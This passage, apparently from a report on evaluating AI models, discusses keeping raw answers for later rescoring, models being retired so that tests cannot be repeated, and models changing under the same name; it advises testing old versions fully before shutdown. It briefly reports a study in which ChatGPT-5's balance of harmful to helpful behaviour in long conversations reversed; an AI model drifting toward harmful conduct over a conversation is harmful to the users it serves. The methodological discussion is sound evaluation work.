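If the raw answers are available, other researchers can rescore them later with a better judge, as Kaplan did by having a second model rate stored replies on a seven-point scale. But they can't ask new questions of a model that no longer runs. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company regularly retires older models, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice period. A *Deprecation notice* posted on its forum in 2026 listed several dated versions of GPT-4o for shutdown on July 23, 2026. Researchers can no longer repeat Timoneda's test on Grok 3.

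A model can also change while its name stays the same. Kaplan cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The evaluator should therefore test the old version in every format while it is still available, even if nobody has planned a comparison. These tests should include reversed wordings, tasks and a second full run. In the invented case, a developer who had saved only the first 2,000 open-ended answers could have corrected the judge's errors but could not have collected the forced-choice answers or task results later.
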